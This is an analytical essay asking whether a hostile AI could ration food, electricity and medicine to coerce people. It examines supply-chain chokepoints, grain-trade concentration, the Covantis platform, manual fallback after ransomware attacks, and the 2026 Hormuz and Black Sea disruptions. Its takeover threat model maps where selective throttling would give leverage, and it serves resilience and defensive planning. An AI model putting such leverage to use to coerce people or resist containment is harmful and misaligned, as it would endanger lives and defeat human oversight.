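# Could an AI control the supply of food, energy and medicine? Chokepoints, software and manual fallback

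## What would let software control who gets supplies

AI control of essential supplies is a hypothetical scenario in which an artificial intelligence acting against human wishes decides who receives food, energy or medicine, and uses that power to make people obey. It is one form of what researchers call loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for situations in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The scenario depends on selective throttling, which means cutting or slowing supply to chosen people, places or firms while others keep theirs. Selective throttling requires a chokepoint, which is a firm, place or system that handles so much of a supply that no alternative could quickly replace it.

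An AI strong enough to control who gets supplies might still have reasons to keep people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the expected death toll of a takeover at around half of all living people, partly because mass killing might make the takeover easier. But killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period, according to the same notes. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that far exceeds human ability, gives human welfare no weight and wants only resources. If people cannot escape it and it is patient, it takes part of what they make and leaves the rest, because ruined people would make less the next year. People's one remaining threat in the model is to produce only enough for subsistence. Thompson does not model rationing, but a ruler able to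 feed the compliant and starve the strikers would have a way to counter that threat. All of this assumes that the AI still needs human output, which it would not if it had enough robots.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists attacks on water and food among the ways a power-seeking AI could gain the ability to threaten people. A reader of that list objected that an AI would lose an open war today because it needs electricity to live and people do not. That understates how much people depend on electricity, since many would be in trouble within days if the water pumps stopped. But an AI that blacked out a whole country would also black out its own data centres there, so it would have to cut off some customers and spare others.

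### How bread, electricity and medicine reach a household

A loaf starts as wheat, which a farmer sells to a merchant or a cooperative. The merchant owns the grain in the silo and hires trucks, trains or barges to carry it to a miller, who sells flour to a bakery. The bakery owns the bread until a supermarket takes delivery, and its own lorries or a haulier's bring the loaves to a distribution centre or straight to the shop. Software approves most of these handovers. The supermarket's ordering system issues an order and the bakery's system accepts it. In the distribution centre, a warehouse management system, which records where goods are and tells people or machines what to pick and ship, releases the pallet. Finally, the till and the shopper's bank approve the sale. These approvals don't change the bread itself, so if the till blocked a sale, a shop manager with a notebook and a cash box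 could still sell the loaf, provided head office allowed it.

A generating company sells electricity to a retail supplier, often through a wholesale market, while separate network companies carry the power over high-voltage lines and then local wires without owning it. In some countries a single utility does all of this. The grid operator's software sends power stations instructions on how much to generate, so that generation matches consumption from second to second, and controllers in substations open and close the circuits. The supplier's billing software keeps the customer's account. Where the meter contains a remote disconnect, a switch that the supplier can open or close from afar, a billing decision can lead to the customer's power being cut off. But no software has to approve each unit of electricity as it arrives, because current flows through a closed circuit until something opens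 it.

A prescription works the other way round, and stops unless software approves it. A manufacturer sells the drug to a wholesaler, which delivers it to a pharmacy, and the pharmacy owns the stock on its shelves. The doctor's software sends the prescription and the pharmacy's software checks it. In the United States, a claim then goes through an intermediary to the computers of the patient's insurer or its agent, which reply within seconds with the amount the patient must pay. The pharmacy may already have the drug on its shelf while it waits for this approval. The approval step failed in 2024, when criminals attacked the claims processor Change Healthcare. A pharmacist can often hand over the drug without approval, but then somebody has to pay the full price or trust that the insurer will pay later.

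### Three kinds of software

Engineers divide the computers along these routes into information technology (IT), which handles orders, records and payments, and operational technology (OT), which runs physical equipment. NIST, the American standards institute, defines OT in a 2023 guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The main example here is industrial control systems, the computers, controllers and screens that operators use to run plants, pipelines and grids. NIST says a short IT outage is usually tolerable, but even a momentary loss of OT may not be. OT typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and is often in remote places that take repair crews a long time to reach.

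The authorisation layer is software that must approve a transaction before anyone can release goods already on hand. Examples include the systems that insurers use to approve pharmacy claims and banks use to approve card payments in shops. This layer is IT, since it moves only data, but its failure can stop supply as completely as a jammed conveyor.

The difference between IT and OT matters a great deal for selective throttling, because customers' names are mostly stored in IT. A substation controller handles circuits, each of which serves a whole street or district, including both loyal and disloyal customers. The billing system holds accounts, addresses and payment histories. Current uses of AI also lean towards IT. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies,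 and partners in five other countries sort AI uses by layer, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive models typically work in the operational layers, while large language models typically work in the business layers, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for OT.

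### Four tests

Whether a hostile AI could use a given step in a supply chain to control people depends on four things.

Restricting one supplier achieves little if its customers can easily switch to another, so control depends first on concentration. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied how governments exploit concentrated networks. They distinguished a "chokepoint effect", the power to cut an adversary off, from a "panopticon effect", the power to watch what passes through. In the messaging network that banks use for transfers, the United States and its allies could compel the central firms both to hand over information and to exclude others. On the internet, the United States could obtain information but had no domestic institutions for ordering exclusions. Exploiting a concentrated network therefore also requires a way to give the central firms orders. Governments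 can use courts and regulators, but an AI would need command of the firms' software or people willing to act for it.

Software controls a stage of the supply chain if goods stop moving when a program withholds an instruction or an approval. The degree of control varies by stage. A lorry driver with a full tank and a known route, for example, can deliver bread even when the dispatch system has failed completely.

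Selectivity is the software operator's ability to cut off one customer while still serving another. It requires controls that can stop supply to a single customer and records that identify that customer. It is weaker for goods that people can carry and share. A family whose bank card stops working can eat bread that a neighbour bought, so an AI trying to starve that family would have to watch the neighbour too.

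The last test is weak manual fallback. Manual fallback means running a system by hand, paper, telephone or local switches when its software is lost or can't be trusted. A system offers an AI lasting leverage when its staff could restore little of it that way. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills workers would need in an outage. Manual fallback also matters for containing a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains that governments might have to shut down networks or even power stations to contain one, and will hesitate if they expect the shutdown to starve their own citizens. The paper therefore names food, medicine and power as priorities for preparation.

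A system can pass one of these four tests and fail the rest, because they measure unrelated things: how concentrated the supply is, whether software controls the machinery, how selectively it can cut people off, and whether staff still know how to do the work by hand. The only bridge to an island concentrates supply completely but has no software worth attacking. A fully automated bakery may be unable to run without its computers, but controlling it gives an AI no leverage if three rivals have idle ovens. Electricity meters with remote disconnects can cut off individual households, but in a country with dozens of suppliers, no single billing system reaches everybody. Software could control who gets supplies only if all four tests were passed at the same step in the supply chain, or at steps that one intruder could control together. Concentrated grain trading and highly automated warehouses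 don't meet that condition if different firms run them on different systems.

### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure market concentration in two ways. CR4 is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of every firm's squared market share. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

Suppose two regions each have eight flour mills. In the east, four mills hold 20% of the market each and four hold 5% each. In the west, one mill holds 65% and the other seven hold 5% each. CR4 is 80% in both. The HHI separates them:

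East: 4 × 20² + 4 × 5² = 1,700

West: 65² + 7 × 5² = 4,400

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classes a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The east is just below the higher threshold, and the west is far above it. *Concentration and Market Shares*, part of an older set of American merger guidelines, favors the index because it includes firms outside the top four and gives the largest firms proportionately more weight.

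Regulators use these bands to judge mergers, but a high score alone does not make a chokepoint, because spare capacity matters as much. If one of the big eastern mills closes, the other seven must raise output by a quarter to fill the gap, while the western giant's rivals would have to nearly triple theirs if it closed. The score also depends on which market is measured. If all eight eastern mills rent their ordering software from the same company, the HHI is 1,700 for flour and 10,000 for the software, and the software figure is more relevant to whether an AI could control the supply.

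### How long stocks last

Between a stoppage and an empty shelf stands the buffer stock, the goods already held downstream, measured in days of normal use. Let stores hold B days of stock, and let manual work restore a share m of the normal flow. Each day customers take one day's worth and the manual effort brings in m, so the stock shrinks by 1 − m. Shelves are empty after

B / (1 − m) days.

Five days of stock lasts about 8 days (5 / 0.6) if supplies keep arriving at 40% of the normal rate and use stays the same. As the flow gets closer to normal, that time rises slowly at first and then very fast.

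| Share of normal flow restored by hand (m) | Days until a 5-day stock runs out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 50 |
| 1 | never |

Raising m from zero to 40% makes stocks last a little over three days longer, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 25 days. People still receive the share m after stocks run out, so in the worked example they get 40% of normal supply on day nine, which is a severe shortage but not a complete cutoff.

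The formula assumes steady demand, so it overestimates how long stock lasts if worried shoppers buy more than usual. At one and a half times the usual rate, the stock in the example lasts 5 / (1.5 − 0.4), or about four and a half days. Rationing everyone to 70% of normal use makes it last nearly 17 days. Holding m fixed may underestimate how long stock lasts, because workers improve with practice. If manual flow rises steadily from zero to normal over ten days, the total shortfall is five days' use, which a five-day stock just covers.

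The formula does not cover two cases. The first is household electricity, where B is practically zero, so any shortfall cuts off somebody's power at once. The second is a selective cut, which an average can hide. If an AI stops all deliveries to a tenth of the shops and leaves the others alone, m across the country is 0.9, which suggests 50 days of grace, but the chosen shops are empty in five days.

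### What the evidence can show

No AI has yet taken control of a country's food or power, so the evidence is indirect, and the case for and against lasting AI control rests mostly on argument. Market and trade data can show who handles how much of a supply, but seldom whose software they run. Surveys record what managers believe they could do by hand, but those who have never tried may overestimate or underestimate it. Engineering analysis is more reliable on physical limits, such as whether a valve has a handwheel. Tests of AI systems on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, measure skill only against equipment chosen and set up in advance. Crisis exercises reveal missing plans and confusion over who is in charge, but participants know the exercise will end within days.

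Reports of real outages are the best guide to manual work because people had to do it while customers waited. However, criminals caused many of those outages, which limits what the reports can prove. A criminal who locks a company's computers wants to be paid and has every reason to leave once that happens, so repairs generally last. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends when people uncouple the systems involved, from adversarial loss of control, in which an intelligent opponent adapts to each countermeasure. An intruder that wanted to stay would interfere with the recovery itself, so the restoration times from criminal cases are probably closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

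## How concentrated grain trading is

A grain trading house buys crops where there is a surplus and sells them where there is a shortage. Its staff buy wheat, corn or soybeans from farmers at an elevator (a site with silos and a truck scale) and store the crop until a train or barge can take it to a port terminal. The house then hires a ship for the voyage and sells the cargo to a miller, a feed maker or a government buying agency. Louis Dreyfus, one of the largest houses, moves about 95 million tonnes of farm products a year, according to Milling MEA's *Louis Dreyfus Company appoints Sébastien Landerretche as Chief Financial Officer*.

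Many importers buy grain by tender, announcing what they need and inviting exporters to bid for the sale. *Dynamic Changes in the Structure and Concentration* (Wilson, Bullock and Dubovoy, 2025) lists Algeria, Bangladesh, Japan and Tunisia among the countries that do so routinely. Tenders make it hard for exporters to coordinate their prices, which gives buyers some bargaining power.

A trading house physically controls the grain in its own silos and terminals. Once a chartered ship sails, the crew works for the shipowner, and the house's control is mostly contractual. It rests on the bill of lading, a document that shows who owns the cargo in transit. About 80% of world grain trade uses the standard contract terms of one body, the Grain and Feed Trade Association (Gafta), according to UkrAgroConsult's *GAFTA Pushes Digitalisation and Sustainability in Global Grain Trade*. Nobody can switch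 these terms off, because they are only text.

Trading houses use software to track what they have bought, where it is and who is due to receive it. The software doesn't physically move grain, but a seller who loses the records may not risk loading a ship. Buyers often pay weeks before a cargo arrives, in exchange for documents.

### Where the 73% figure came from

Journalists and campaigners often write that four firms, ADM, Bunge, Cargill and Louis Dreyfus (the "ABCDs"), control 70 to 90% of the world's grain trade. OFI Magazine, a trade journal for oils and fats, repeated a figure of about 90% in July 2025. If these figures were right, an AI that controlled the four companies' computers could starve whole countries.

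Wilson and colleagues, agricultural economists at North Dakota State University, traced the number back. Most of its recent versions cite a 2012 Oxfam report by Murphy, Burch and Clapp, which put the four firms' share at 73%. Oxfam had taken this from an undated paper by the Australian Wheat Board, which had taken it from an unpublished 2004 Boston Consulting Group report on the privatisation of Australia's grain trade. The consultants had added up the revenues of seven companies from their annual reports and worked out how much of the total belonged to the largest.

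Revenue is a poor measure of grain shipped, because trading houses also mill flour, crush oilseeds and make biofuel. A worse problem is that the total included only seven companies and left out every other trader in the world. In one set of shipping records that Wilson and colleagues later collected, the four largest firms have 31% of the trade and the seven largest international houses have 45%. Counting only those seven would raise the four firms' share to 69% (31 divided by 45).

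Some of the higher figures come from older sources. Dan Morgan's 1979 book *Merchants of Grain* attributed 80 to 90% of exports from each of four origins, including the United States and Argentina, to five firms. Those numbers may have been more accurate then, although an unofficial estimate for American exports in 1974/75 gave the top four firms only 61% of wheat and about 40% of corn and soybeans. A 2025 estimate of 50 to 60% for the world is flawed because, like the Australian one, it leaves out the smaller traders.

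### What the shipping records show

Wilson and colleagues used records of individual cargoes from 2020 to 2023, covering about 80% of world trade in grains and oilseeds. They sorted the cargoes by terms of sale, which gave 62,271 free-on-board (FOB) shipments and 48,098 cost-and-freight (CNF) shipments. In an FOB sale, the exporter's job ends when the grain is on the ship, and the buyer arranges and pays for the voyage. In a CNF sale, the exporter arranges and pays for shipping to the port of import. FOB shares therefore indicate who controls the loading, and CNF shares indicate who controls both the loading and the ship.

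| Trade, 2020–2023 | CR4, FOB | CR4, CNF |
|---|---|---|
| All grains and oilseeds, world | 31% | 27% |
| Wheat, world | 21% | 16% |
| Corn, world | 43% | 36% |
| Soybeans, world | 45% | 38% |
| All exports from the United States | 45% | 37% |
| All imports into China | 44% | 39% |

The four largest firms by FOB sales were Cargill, COFCO, ADM and Louis Dreyfus. COFCO, a Chinese state company, is not on the usual list of four major traders. Wilson and colleagues call competition in the trade "fierce" and see no reason to think any one firm could exert market power.

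About a fifth of the shipments in their data, though, have no named trader (21% of FOB and 22% of CNF), partly because some exporters hide their identities. These shipments count towards the total but not towards any firm's share. If they belong to the same firms in the same proportions as the rest, the four leaders' FOB share rises from 31% to about 39%. If the leaders own all of them, it rises to 52%. The economists therefore slightly understate the problem when they argue that the missing names would affect the results only if the dominant firms were behind most of the unnamed shipments. For wheat sold CNF, named traders account for only 58% of shipments, and the 16% share becomes about 28% on the same proportional assumption. All of these shares are still far below 73%.

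The report gives the HHI for world FOB trade as 855 in a table and 885 in its conclusions, but neither figure fits the market shares. Four firms together hold 31% and three more hold a combined 14%, so the index cannot exceed about 775, however those shares are divided. The table also gives 855 for Chinese imports, where the top four firms hold 44%, so the world figure may be a copying error. Both 855 and 885 are below 1,000, where the U.S. Department of Justice's band for moderate concentration begins.

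Market share may understate how much the world depends on the largest grain traders. Wilson and colleagues statistically grouped traders by the size and spread of their business, and one group contained seven firms (the ABCDs, COFCO, Viterra and the American cooperative CHS). On average, each of the seven ships from about 14 origins to 92 destinations, compared with about two origins and 12 destinations for firms in the next group. If a harvest fails in one country, one of these seven firms can supply the same customer from another continent, which most small exporters can't do.

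If an average-sized firm among the seven stopped shipping, all the other firms would have to ship about 7% more to make up for it, which seems manageable. The increase would be about 82% if all seven stopped, and the remaining firms would need the seven's terminals to ship that much.

### Where fewer firms control the grain

Grain trading is more concentrated in some countries and crops than the world average suggests. Six major traders (ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Louis Dreyfus, COFCO and Viterra) sold 62% of Brazil's FOB shipments and 61% of Argentina's, compared with 50% in the United States and 31% in Australia. They sold 55% of soybeans but 26% of wheat. The six are named as sellers of 22% of the European Union's FOB shipments, the lowest share for any exporter except Russia, but more than half of the EU's shipments have no named trader, so their actual share could be higher.

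In the United States, concentration varies by type of facility. The top four firms had 23% of grain storage and 31% of port facilities in 2024. At river terminals, which load barges, the top four had 70%, and the HHI was 1,535. A farmer near a river terminal may have few other places to sell, regardless of how concentrated the world market is. Only two of the four river operators, ADM and Cargill, are ABCDs, and nothing in the market data suggests that the four use the same software.

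Western grain traders had mostly left Russia by 2023, and a handful of Russian exporters took over under close government direction. The agriculture ministry set unofficial minimum prices, and exporters who registered sales below them had trouble getting the plant-health certificates their grain needed to clear customs. The ministry could therefore delay one firm's exports while others kept loading, without seizing a silo or blocking a port. To do the same, a hostile AI would need control of the officials or their computers.

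### What the Bunge–Viterra merger changed

Bunge completed its takeover of Viterra on 2 July 2025. China's regulator gave the last outstanding approval in June, after Canada and the European Union had approved the deal with conditions. The two companies' combined network has 55 port terminals and more than 350 grain storage sites, according to Farm Policy News' *Bunge Completes $8 Billion Merger with Grain Trader Viterra*.

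A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares to the HHI. If the shares are a and b, the index contained a² + b² before the merger and contains (a + b)² after it, and the difference is 2ab. Wilson and colleagues' figures leave about 14% of world FOB trade for Bunge, Viterra and CHS together. The increase would be largest if CHS had nothing and the other two had 7% each:

2 × 7 × 7 = 98 points

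So the merger added at most 98 points to the world index, or about 157 if the unnamed cargoes are split in the same proportions as the rest. On the original figures, the four largest firms' share (CR4) rises from 31% to at most 38%, which is not enough to turn an open market into a closed one.

The effect could be much greater in a single country. If two exporters each had 15% of a country's trade, their merger would add 450 points to its concentration index, and Bunge and Viterra were both large exporters of Brazilian soybeans and corn. If Bunge later moves Viterra's silos and terminals onto its own ordering systems, one intrusion could reach sites that two companies used to run separately. That may matter more for an AI seeking control than the increase in concentration, and no index would measure it.

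### Is the software more concentrated than the firms?

The biggest trading houses already share one piece of software. Covantis, a company in Geneva, runs an online platform that traders use after a sale to tell the seller which ship will collect the grain, pass on instructions and exchange documents. ADM, Bunge, Cargill, COFCO, Louis Dreyfus and Viterra founded it in 2020. *Marubeni set to become equal shareholder in trader led Swiss blockchain startup* (Byrne, 2021) reported that the Japanese trading company Marubeni then agreed to join with equal ownership and rights. Since Bunge now owns Viterra, two of the seven stakes presumably belong to one group.

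Covantis, a software platform for grain exports, handled 76% of Brazil's exports, 53% of those from the United States, 51% of Argentina's and 34% of Canada's, according to the company's 2023 update, as summarised in Ledger Insights' *Cargill backed DLT agribusiness firm Covantis prepares to launch eBL*. A 76% share gives a market an HHI of at least 5,776, several times any figure in Wilson and colleagues' study, so software for grain exports is much more concentrated than grain exporting, at least in Brazil.

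By 2026 more than 55 trading firms were using Covantis, and Gafta puts the previous year's volume at over 808 million tonnes. That figure includes repeat sales of the same grain, because traders often resell a cargo several times before it is loaded and Covantis counts each sale. Its chief executive, Petya Sechanova, explained this in Commodity Conversations' *A Conversation with Petya Sechanova* (2023), and also said that no shareholder can veto strategic decisions and that users can see only their own data. Those rules protect competitors from each other, but they would not necessarily stop an intruder who had taken over the platform. Sechanova named cyberattack first among the risks that worried her, and reliability second.

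If Covantis went down, traders could do the same work by email and telephone, as they did before the platform existed and many still do. Contract deadlines allow some delay. Under one common Gafta contract for European grain, a seller has three business days after the date of the bill of lading to tell the buyer which cargo is theirs, according to the law firm HFW. An outage of a few hours would be a nuisance, but one of a few weeks would mean late documents, penalties and ships waiting in port.

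Grain traders can also fall back on paper. The founders of Covantis put their post-trade work on the platform from the start without running a second system alongside it, according to Global Trade Review's *Covantis blockchain platform for soft commodities trade goes live*. But the bill of lading stayed mostly on paper. By December 2025, traders had used electronic bills on Covantis for only about 5 million tonnes of grain and oilseeds, on 80 ships, according to BIMCO's *The global agri commodity trade joins digital trade movement* (2025). Brazil alone exported 107 million tonnes of soybeans that year.

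Trading companies are choosing to reduce this fallback. More than 39 of them, including all four ABCDs, have signed a letter committing them to electronic documents. They have good reasons, since couriers are slow and paper is easy to forge. After ten years of automation, there may also be few people left who have ever done the paperwork by hand. Sechanova recalled that new staff at Cargill quickly mastered this routine work, got bored and left for more exciting jobs, which was one of her reasons for automating it.

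### How an Iowa cooperative took in grain on paper

In September 2021, a criminal group called BlackMatter attacked NEW Cooperative, a farmer-owned grain business in Iowa. The attack is the best-known test of manual work at the farm end of the grain trade. The group used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and demanded $5.9 million. The cooperative had 60 elevator sites (Clayton 2021, *Iowa Grain Cooperative Hacked*), and the harvest was just beginning. Managers took the computers offline to contain the attack.

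The silos and scales still worked, but the record system did not. Staff wrote each truck's weight and grain moisture on paper tickets, which farmers said slowed deliveries considerably, according to Insurance Journal's *Russia-Linked Ransomware Group Hits Iowa Grain Cooperative, Violating Biden Warning* (2021). Staff needed both measurements because buyers pay by weight and damp grain spoils in storage. Nobody published how many trucks were handled per hour, so we can't calculate m, the share of normal flow that manual work restores. But the deliveries show that m was well above zero within days.

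Animal feed was the more urgent problem because livestock must eat every day, while corn can stand in the field for a while. The attacked systems controlled livestock feeding schedules, irrigation and the distribution of stock, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Ernst, 2021). The cooperative also found workarounds to distribute feed, according to a person close to the business cited in *NEW Coop victim of cyberattack* (Bajak, 2021).

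### Could an AI ration grain through the traders?

The grain trade as a whole is not concentrated enough to meet the test for control. The four largest traders sell less than a third of the grain in the records, or perhaps two-fifths if cargoes with no named seller are divided among the traders. Brazil, Argentina and American river terminals come closer to meeting the test.

Software controls only part of the grain trade. An intruder in a trading house's systems could delay contracts, payments and ship bookings, but people can also handle these by telephone. Covantis is the only system where a single intrusion would affect many firms at once, but its role begins at the loading port and it doesn't operate any of the machinery there.

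The grain trade is most exposed to selective refusal, because each cargo has a named seller and buyer and a known destination. But the buyer is a mill or a government, so a trader can refuse Egypt more easily than it can refuse a particular family in Cairo. Even a country that Cargill won't supply can buy Cargill's grain from a reseller, unless the AI also watches every intermediary.

Manual fallback is good for now, and an importer can also protect itself by buying from another seller, though it matters how quickly it can switch. OFI Magazine (2026) reported that at the start of January 2026 Sinograin, China's state stockpiler, ordered about 600,000 tonnes of American soybeans for shipment from March. Loading would therefore start roughly two months after the order, and the voyage would add more time. Sinograin was buying for planned delivery, so a desperate buyer could probably get a shipment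 sooner, for instance by paying more for a cargo already at sea.

The formula for buffer stocks gives a rough idea of whether an importer could wait two months for replacement cargoes. An importer with 30 days of grain in store, whose suppliers match the world averages, would lose 31% of its supply if the four largest houses stopped selling to it and everyone else carried on. Its stock would then last 30 / 0.31, or about 97 days. For wheat, where the four leaders have 21%, it would last about 143 days. An importer that bought only from Brazil and lost all six major houses there would have 48 days. If replacement cargoes took two months to load, it would have to ration grain or pay for faster supplies.

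China's main weakness as a soybean importer is its reliance on Brazil. China has bought at least 70% of Brazil's soybean exports every year since 2020, according to Argus Media. At 2025 volumes, 70% is about 75 million tonnes, or roughly two-thirds of China's soybean imports. China could buy those beans through a different trading firm by signing a new contract, but replacing Brazil would require another country with a surplus harvest and a working rail and sea route to export it.

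## What blocked straits and railways do to food supply

An importer that changes its grain trader may still need the same strait, canal or railway. In 2017 Rob Bailey and Laura Wellesley of the London think tank Chatham House published an early map of such places, *Chokepoints and Vulnerabilities in Global Food Trade*, which covered ports and inland transport as well as sea passages. The Bosporus, the Strait of Gibraltar, the Panama Canal and the Strait of Malacca each carry more than 10% of the world's grain exports.

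*Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) estimates how often each of 24 sea passages might close and what that would cost across all kinds of goods.

### Pricing a blocked strait

For each passage and each hazard, the model multiplies four things:

expected trade disrupted per year = P × (T / 365) × S × D

P is the chance of the event in any one year, T is the value of a year's trade through the passage, S is the share of traffic that stops, and D is the number of days it lasts. For drought at the Panama Canal, the model assumes an event once in 40 years that stops a third of traffic for 250 days. Its answer of $4.3 billion a year implies that about $750 billion of goods use the canal annually:

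1/40 × (750 / 365) × 1/3 × 250 ≈ $4.3 billion

The $4.3 billion annual loss is a long-run average. Drought disrupts about $171 billion of trade in one year out of 40 and none in the other 39. Across all 24 passages, eight hazards, from cyclones to wars, disrupt an average of $192 billion of trade a year, or 0.77% of world trade.

Most of that trade still arrives, because ships can wait or take another route. In the model, a ship diverts if the blockage will last longer than the detour, and a detour of 5,000 km takes about a week. Verschuur and colleagues count the cost of delay (1% of the cargo's value per day), extra sailing, more expensive insurance, lost canal tolls, and production that stops when importers run out of stock. These come to $10.7 billion a year. Diversions also tie up ships, which raises container freight rates and adds $3.4 billion, for a total of about $14 billion. The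 paper's discussion section gives the freight cost as $7.6 billion, with no explanation for the difference.

Whether ships have a detour matters more than how much trade is at stake. In the model, expected disruption at the Taiwan Strait is $37.3 billion of trade a year, but expected losses are only $0.9 billion because ships can easily sail round the island. The Strait of Hormuz is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. Expected disruption there is $1.9 billion a year and expected losses are $0.4 billion, so the loss per dollar of disrupted trade is about nine times as high.

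The $1.9 billion is an annual average, so the 2026 closure of Hormuz doesn't refute the model, even though the figure looks low in comparison. About 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass through the strait, and at $70 a barrel a complete stop would disrupt $1.9 billion of oil in less than a day and a half. A total closure lasting nine months once every two centuries would produce the same average. The closure does show that an average is of little use to anyone deciding how much grain to store. The estimate for conflict between states also rests on a record that ends in 2014. And because the model measures trade in dollars, a container of phones counts for far more than the same weight of wheat.

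Anyone using the model to see which countries depend on which passages should check the version of the data. According to a note on the accompanying dataset, *Maritime chokepoint dependencies and systemic risks* (2025), the original figures for countries' imports and exports contained an error, and a revised file is provided. The Environmental Change Institute, the Oxford group behind the research, has also put the trade at risk at $88 billion for Suez and $117 billion for the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, which are double the paper's figures after rounding. Counting every cargo twice, as one country's export and another's import, would double the figures, but the institute does not explain the difference.

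### The closure of Hormuz

Fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by more than 95% at its lowest. According to the Environmental Change Institute, an average of 95 ships a day had used the strait in 2025, 55 of them tankers, and the number dropped below ten. Traffic fell this far without a physical blockade because insurers cancelled war-risk cover, which pays out if a weapon damages a ship, and few owners will send a tanker anywhere without it.

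An interim deal to end the war brought some ships back in June, but traffic had fallen again by late August. On 24 August two tankers crossed, the lowest daily count of commodity ships since early May (MarineLink, *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low*, 2026). Twelve commodity ships crossed on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, down from 35 the weekend before (Tan, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026). In the first 19 days of November, tanker crossings rose to more than 26 a day, according to the ship tracker Vortexa, even though Iran was attacking more tankers and insurance fees were close to their wartime highs (gCaptain, *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase*, 2026).

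Early in December, however, the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service, put crossings at 6% of the prewar level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). The two counts differ partly because the center's covers only ships whose transponders were on, and its baseline is 138 ships a day instead of 95. Its 6% works out at about eight ships a day. Many tankers cross with their transponders off, and Vortexa tries to include those. Its count of 26 tankers a day, whose crews crossed at great danger, is nearly half the 55 a day of 2025. That fits an estimate, also carried by EconoTimes, that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil a day were still getting out.

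### Fertiliser, and why the 2026 harvest held up

The Gulf's fertiliser exports matter more to food supply than its oil exports. Gulf producers turn cheap natural gas into ammonia and then into urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser. They also remove sulphur from oil and gas, and manufacturers elsewhere use it to make the acid that turns phosphate rock into fertiliser. Countries around the Gulf normally supply roughly a third of the world's urea exports and almost half of its sulphur exports. Both are heavy and cheap, so only small amounts can leave by lorry.

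The United Nations proposed a protected corridor for fertiliser ships. Fertiliser exports began to recover in late June, but Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) linked that to the interim deal between the warring sides. The recovery was fragile. On 10 September only seven ships crossed the strait, one carrying fertiliser, according to Al-Monitor's *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026).

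Yet on 4 December FAO, the United Nations' food agency, forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7% less than in 2025 but still the second-largest on record. Timing explains much of this. Farmers in the northern hemisphere had sown their winter wheat months before the war, and many had probably bought their spring fertiliser too. Dealers also held stocks of it, and a farmer who can't get urea in May loses only part of the yield.

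The next crop has had less protection. FAO reports that high fertiliser and fuel prices are discouraging planting in several big producing countries, and that South African farmers may sow about 10% less maize. But it expects maize to do well in Argentina and planting to increase in Brazil, so a poor harvest in 2027 is a risk but far from certain. If the harvest does fall short, economists will have trouble working out how much of the shortfall the Hormuz disruption caused, because the El Niño weather pattern threatens some of the same fields.

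Because of this delay, a ruler who withholds fertiliser would need half a year or more to hurt anyone, and in the meantime farmers can change crops, spread manure or buy from another supplier. The tactic might suit an AI that could wait that long, but it would be too slow to break a strike.

### The Black Sea blockade

In the summer of 2026 a second route closed, this one used to ship grain itself. Russia and Ukraine had stepped up attacks on each other's ports and merchant ships. On 10 July, restrictions began on shipping in the Sea of Azov, which many smaller Russian grain ports use. Ukraine's ports around Odesa effectively stopped work at the end of July, and drone strikes then closed the big Russian terminals at Novorossiysk.

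By 19 August, Russia and Ukraine had lost more than 97% of their Black Sea grain export capacity, according to gCaptain's *Russia and Ukraine's Black Sea Grain Exports Grind to a Virtual Halt* (2026). They had been shipping an average of 7.2 million tonnes a month. The one Russian grain terminal still officially open could handle about 160,000 tonnes a month.

Some wheat buyers waited, since they had large stocks and good harvests at home. Others bought elsewhere. Schuler (2026) reported in *Black Sea Tensions Lead Grain Buyers to Tap Baltic States* that exporters in the Baltic states saw demand rise. Importers also turned to the United States and Australia, which charge more. Only eight countries bought Russian wheat in September, down from 26 a year earlier. Egypt was still the largest customer, but between 10 and 20 September it bought less than a third as much as in the same days of 2025,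 according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Few Countries Purchase Russian Wheat After Black Sea Trade Stalls* (2026).

Tue Vuong, a miller in Vietnam, had four cargoes on order when he learned that they would not sail. gCaptain's *The Other Hormuz* (2026) reports that they equalled roughly a fifth of what his company uses in a year, or about 73 days of milling. The cargoes were stopped because of the sea they were to ship from, not because anyone had targeted him.

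Exporters looked for other routes, and their progress gives a rare measure of how fast people can replace a lost one. Ukraine sent grain by rail, by road and through ports on the Danube, and its agriculture minister hoped these routes would carry half of normal exports. *Black Sea Shipping Attacks Hammer Russian and Ukrainian Grain Exports* (Good, 2026) reports that Ukraine's ports, including those on the Danube, shipped 810,000 tonnes in September, 39% of the 2.1 million shipped a year earlier.

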